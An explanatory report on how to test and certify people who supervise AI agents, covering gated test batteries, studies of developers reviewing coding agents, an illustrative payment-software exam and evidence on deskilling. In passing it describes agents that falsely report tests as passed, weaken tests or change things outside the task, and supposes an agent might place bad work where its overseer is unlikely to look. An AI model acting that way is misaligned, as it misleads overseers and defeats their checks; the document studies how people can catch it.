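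Immediate feedback makes covert testing fairer and helps people learn, but it can also mislead them. A screener who has just found a fake gun may assume that the rest of the bag is safe, so she has to inspect it again. If the employer reveals a planted AI error, the overseer should likewise review the restored output as a new case.

A library can contain only errors that somebody has thought of. The CT tool's next update may introduce a new kind, and a radiologist who has learned the library may be no better than her colleagues at spotting it. The hospital should therefore search for new failures after each update. It should also keep some errors out of training and routine insertion, and use them to test whether people can find a fault they have never seen.

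## A proposed test for people who supervise AI agents

The CT tool and the airport's bomb detector assess an image and leave the rest to a person. An AI agent plans and carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, so its overseer must make decisions before, during and after the work.

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why some customers receive two invoices, and to fix the problem. The overseer first decides what the agent may read and change. It can find the cause by reading the billing records, so she should not yet let it change them. She then reviews and approves its plan. Halfway through, the agent discovers that the duplicates come from an accounting system that another team owns, so the plan no longer makes sense. She can narrow the task to the part her team controls, restore a saved version of the software, restart the agent with better instructions, or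 escalate to the other team. When the agent reports that it has fixed the problem and run the tests, she has to check that it did both.

If an agent has already done something irreversible when it asks for approval, the overseer is only being notified and controls nothing, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. But an agent that asks about every step causes a different problem, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval fatigue". People confirm so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

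### What existing tests leave out

Verí searched 24 publications for a validated test of how well an individual supervises AI agents and found none that covered the full set of tasks. Besides the decisions in the invoice example, his list of tasks includes keeping the agent that wrote the work separate from whoever reviews it, preventing agents from overwriting each other's work, and finishing with a record of which checks failed or never ran.

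Some tests cover parts of the list. One set of measures scores how well teams of people and agents prepare, carry out and adjust their work in a game, but it does not score the person separately. Verí's search was not exhaustive, but targeted, and he alone judged what each test covered, so he may have missed a suitable test.

He proposes a battery with four layers:

| Layer | What it measures | Suggested instrument |
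|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Knowledge of AI | AICOS short form or GLAT |
| Epistemic oversight | Whether the person checks what an AI claims | A 13-item questionnaire, plus a short checking task |
| Reliance | How the person shares work with an AI | A questionnaire after a realistic problem |
| Operational challenge | Permissions, plans, recovery and checking of results | A simulation built for the job |

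The questionnaire on checking has better evidence behind it than most self-ratings. In studies totaling 1,341 people, those who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. But participants had nothing to gain from overrating themselves. Someone whose job depends on the result can easily tell that her employer wants the answer "I verify important claims", so an employer should rely on the checking task and use the questionnaires for coaching. The simulation matters most for certification, but nobody has built it yet.

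Verí suggests non-compensatory rules for combining the layers. A candidate would have to pass every layer, and could not make up for a bad result in one with a good result in another, as she could if the scores were added. Excellent knowledge of AI, for example, would not make up for giving an agent permission to change files during a task that only required reading them. Some dangerous acts could also cause an automatic fail.

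The reasoning is sound for skills that cannot make up for each other at work. However, Verí has no data showing that the battery or its gates identify safe overseers better than a single score would, and he presents both as designs that still need validation.

### How gates fail competent people

Every gate is a noisy measurement, so each one gives a competent person another chance to fail by bad luck. If she has a 95% chance of passing each of four gates, and her results are independent, her chance of passing all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

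| Gates | Competent people who fail, if each gate passes 95% of them | If each gate passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% |
| 8 | 34% | 57% |

The true figures will be somewhat lower if the same people tend to have trouble at several gates, for instance because they read slowly. Automatic fails add up in the same way. If a competent person has a 1% chance of a disqualifying slip on each task, 18% of competent people will make at least one such slip in 20 tasks.

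If people who fail a gate can retake just that gate once, only about 1% of competent people would fail the four 95% gates. But an incompetent person with a 30% chance of passing a gate by luck would have a 51% chance with two attempts. Longer tests at each gate reduce both kinds of error, so an employer with ten hours of testing time will usually do better with three longer gates than with eight short ones.

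### What overseers of agents do at work

A tester needs to know how people oversee agents in practice to decide what the simulation should contain. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits on the agent in advance, planned the work with it, sometimes watched it, and reviewed the result. A test limited to reviewing finished work would leave out much of this.

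The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small, quick tasks. Some found it hard to correct an agent that had gone off track. One reported having to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again because redirecting it did not work. The developers also relied on four shortcuts when reviewing finished work, and a tester can write an item for each.

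| Shortcut | Item that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan is good, but the agent departed from it in one step |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests leave out one of the requirements |
| Skimming the summary of changes | The summary omits a file that the agent changed |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | The code is in a language the candidate barely knows, and she should ask for help |

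Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. An examiner should therefore not take marks off for skimming alone. A candidate who skims most of a change, reads the risky part closely and finds the fault has done the job well. The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. A test could include both kinds of work and check that the candidate spends her time where a mistake would do the most harm.

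Choosing what to check is a skill in itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

An examination lasting a few hours cannot measure whether a person will stay interested in oversight work for months, because a candidate can easily stay interested for one morning, especially with a certificate at stake. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and give feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and could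 not tell whether their feedback changed anything. By the end of term, they were describing the work as a chore.

They were also unsure what they were aiming for. One had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another, and noticed the inconsistency. With no agreed standard, an examiner could not have said which judgement was wrong. If an employer cannot write such a standard, the job itself is poorly defined, and the employer can learn this before testing anyone.

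### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In the closest existing experiment to such a test, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

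In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults. The researchers traced where the other attempts went wrong:

| Stage reached | Attempts, of 71 |
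|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without going through all these stages. The biggest loss came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. A tester who counted how often people checked would have rated nearly everyone as diligent. Confidence was also a poor guide, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts. Frequent use of agents did not predict success, but programming skill did. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

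Two other results matter for the design of an examination. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so scores would not be comparable between candidates given different tasks. Participants also fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first round but 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. One said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the gain, but a candidate in an examination expects traps from the start, so her score may be closer to the second-round results than to her performance in ordinary work.

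The experiment could not show which people were good overseers. Of the 35 people with results for both silent faults, six fixed both, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If all 35 had been equally able, chance alone would have produced about five, 17 and 13. The link with programming skill suggests that they did differ in ability, but two faults per person are far too few to measure those differences.

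### An illustrative examination

The following test is an invented example for someone who approves an agent's changes to a company's payment software. Nobody has tried it, and the company would have to adjust every number.

The company uses the score only to decide whether this person may approve small changes on her own. Anyone who fails keeps working with a second reviewer and can try again. Failing a competent person therefore takes some of a colleague's time, while passing an incompetent one could cost customers money, so the company can be fairly strict.

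The candidate reviews 48 changes in four sessions, with ten minutes for each change. She sees what she would see at work: the request, the agent's plan, the altered code, the test results and the agent's summary. She can run the code, question the agent, approve the change, send it back or ask a colleague. Sixteen of the changes are faulty. Some miss a requirement, as in the refund example, and others alter something outside the task, weaken a test so that it passes, or come with a false report. The faults are spread unevenly, with two in one session and seven in another, so that she cannot work out how many are left.

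Each faulty change has a matching correct version, and half of the candidates see each version. The company should also avoid placing every silent fault straight after an obvious one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is very uncertain, but the order of tasks could affect scores.

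She then does eight 15-minute drills with a working agent, on a copy of the system that contains no real customer data. There are two drills on each of four topics: permissions, a plan that new information may have overturned, how to recover, and the agent's final report. For permissions, plans and final reports, she needs to intervene in one drill, while in the other the agent is doing fine. For example, the agent reports in both final-report drills that all 212 tests passed, which is true in one, but in the other the log shows that it skipped nine. She has to intervene in both recovery drills, but restarting is the best choice in one and a small correction is enough in the other, so someone who always restarts earns only half the marks.

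| Gate | Needed to pass | Chance that a good approver passes | Chance that a weak approver passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 faulty changes | Stop 12 | 98% | 4% |
| 32 sound changes | Approve 28 | 98% | 2% |
| 8 drills | Handle 6 correctly | 96% | 14% |

The good approver in this table stops 90% of faulty changes, approves 95% of sound ones and handles 90% of drills correctly. The weak approver's figures are 50%, 70% and 50%. About 7% of good approvers would fail at least one gate. The examination is worse at telling apart people between these two levels. For example, someone who stops only 60% of faulty changes would have a 17% chance of passing the gate for faulty changes.

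A candidate gets credit for stopping a faulty change only if she identifies the fault or shows an input that gives the wrong result. Otherwise she could get credit for rejecting the refund code because she disliked its variable names. She does not have to repair the fault, since at work she can send the change back. The company also records how far she got with each fault she missed, because a person who never tests refunds needs different training from one who tests them and misreads the result. This record does not affect her score.

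The only automatic fail is for letting the agent delete customer records when the task does not require it. Two people watch the recording before the fail counts, in case the screen was confusing.

A candidate could still pass after failing both drills on the agent's final report. Separate pass marks for the four kinds of drill would prevent this, but with only two drills of each kind, they would mostly measure luck. If candidates had to get both drills of every kind right, a good approver would pass only 43% of the time. A company that worries about false reports should add more drills on the final report.

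The whole examination takes ten hours, which is reasonable for someone who will approve hundreds of changes to a payment system but excessive for someone who uses an agent to tidy spreadsheets.

### The evidence it would need

Before the company relied on the result, it would need evidence for each of the four inferences in Kane's validity argument.

| Inference | What the company would have to show |
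|---|---|
| Scoring | The faulty changes are faulty, the sound ones are sound, and markers agree on who has identified a fault |
| Generalisation | People get similar results on a second set of changes with different faults |
| Extrapolation | People who pass let fewer faulty changes through at work than people who fail |
| Decision | The gates make fewer costly mistakes than a simpler rule, such as one total score |

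The sound changes are harder to prepare for scoring than the faulty ones, because an agent wrote them and they may contain faults that nobody planted. Several engineers should search them for faults, with much more time than a candidate gets, and a candidate who finds a real fault that the engineers missed should get credit for it.

To test generalisation, the company could give 50 people two versions of the examination and analyse the results with generalizability theory. A smaller company could not do this alone, so it would have to share a set of cases with other companies that use the same agent.

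Extrapolation from test scores to people's work is the weakest step at present. Verí suggests comparing scores with samples of people's work 30 and 60 days later. For approvers, a second engineer could review a random sample of the changes each person had approved, without knowing that person's score. The comparison would also have to include people who failed, which is possible because they go on reviewing changes alongside a colleague. If each reviewer records a verdict before seeing the other's, the company can compare them fairly. Even a good result would apply only to small changes, because an approver who can find the fault in 60 lines may not be able to find one in 3,000.

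When deciding, the company should also consider how the examination changes people's behaviour. If approvers who pass start sending back twice as many sound changes as before, the gate for sound changes is too lenient or the examination has taught them to expect traps. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers may reuse data on how people oversee agents to judge their general performance, which would give overseers a reason to aim for a good score.

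### When the agent is better than the examiner

The test works only if somebody knows which changes are faulty. As agents improve, they will increasingly produce work that the examiners cannot judge. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. An examiner who knew as little Go could not write an answer key by reading the code.

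Planted faults solve part of this problem, because breaking something is easier than judging it. If a tester changes working code so that it ignores refunds, she knows the result is wrong, even if she only half understands the code and is a weaker programmer than the agent.

However, planted faults, like the fake threats in an airport's library, include only what someone has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, because people build agents to handle situations without step-by-step instructions. The faults that matter most may also differ systematically from planted ones. If an agent can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect, its bad work may end up there, whereas human testers plant faults where they themselves would look.

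A company can roughly estimate how many faults its testers miss by having two teams independently search the same finished work. Suppose one team finds 20 real faults in 100 of the agent's changes, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the faults the first team found. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total, and the teams have missed about five of them. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The estimate is too low when some faults are hard for everyone to find, and it completely leaves out any kind of fault that neither team can detect.

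Some faults are also discovered only after the work is in use. A change that looked fine in March may be found in June to charge customers twice, and the company can then add it to the examination with a known answer. Such cases come from the agent's real mistakes, including kinds that no tester had imagined, but they arrive late and leave out faults that nobody ever discovers. In some fields a computer can check the work immediately, for instance by verifying a formal proof, although a person must still judge whether the proof addresses the right question.

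Some parts of the overseer's job do not require judging the quality of the work. An examiner who cannot follow the agent's code can still see whether the candidate gave the agent more access than it needed, kept an earlier version to restore, or accepted a report of tests that never ran. These drills should remain usable for longer than the code reviews. They measure whether a person limits the damage from faults she may be unable to detect, so a company should not present a good result as evidence that she can detect them.

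### When a pass should expire

A pass on the examination applies to one agent and to the person's skill when she took it. The agent may change before her skill does. As with an update to the CT tool, a new model may make different mistakes, and an approver who relies on her knowledge of the old one could then look in the wrong places.

Her own skill may also fade. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise a machine stop practising the work they need to understand. The best-known direct evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months afterwards. The study compared 1,443 procedures but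 was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI detector, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

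| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better after the AI than before it, so they had apparently neither learned from it nor lost skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial is therefore evidence against skill loss but does not rule it out. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls its results reassuring.

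These doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, and the AI only pointed out possible polyps. A developer who delegates all her programming gives up much more practice, so she might lose more skill. Developers say agents make it harder to understand the code they review, but nobody seems to have measured how their ability to find faults changes over a year.

Until somebody does, any fixed period of validity is a guess. A company could let passes expire after a year, or earlier if it changes the model or discovers a new kind of fault. It could also give approvers a short check every few months with six new faults, at least four of which they must stop. An approver who catches 90% of faults would pass 98% of the time, so a failure is a strong reason to repeat the full examination. But an approver whose catch rate had dropped to 50% would still pass about one check in three, and would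 have about a 4% chance of passing three in a row.

If her results do get worse, the company needs to know why. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and the company can also use this work to measure her skill. If the approver still finds faults in a colleague's code as well as she did a year ago, she has kept her skill, and the more likely cause is the new model's mistakes or her trust in it. If she has become worse at this too, she probably needs to spend more time programming.
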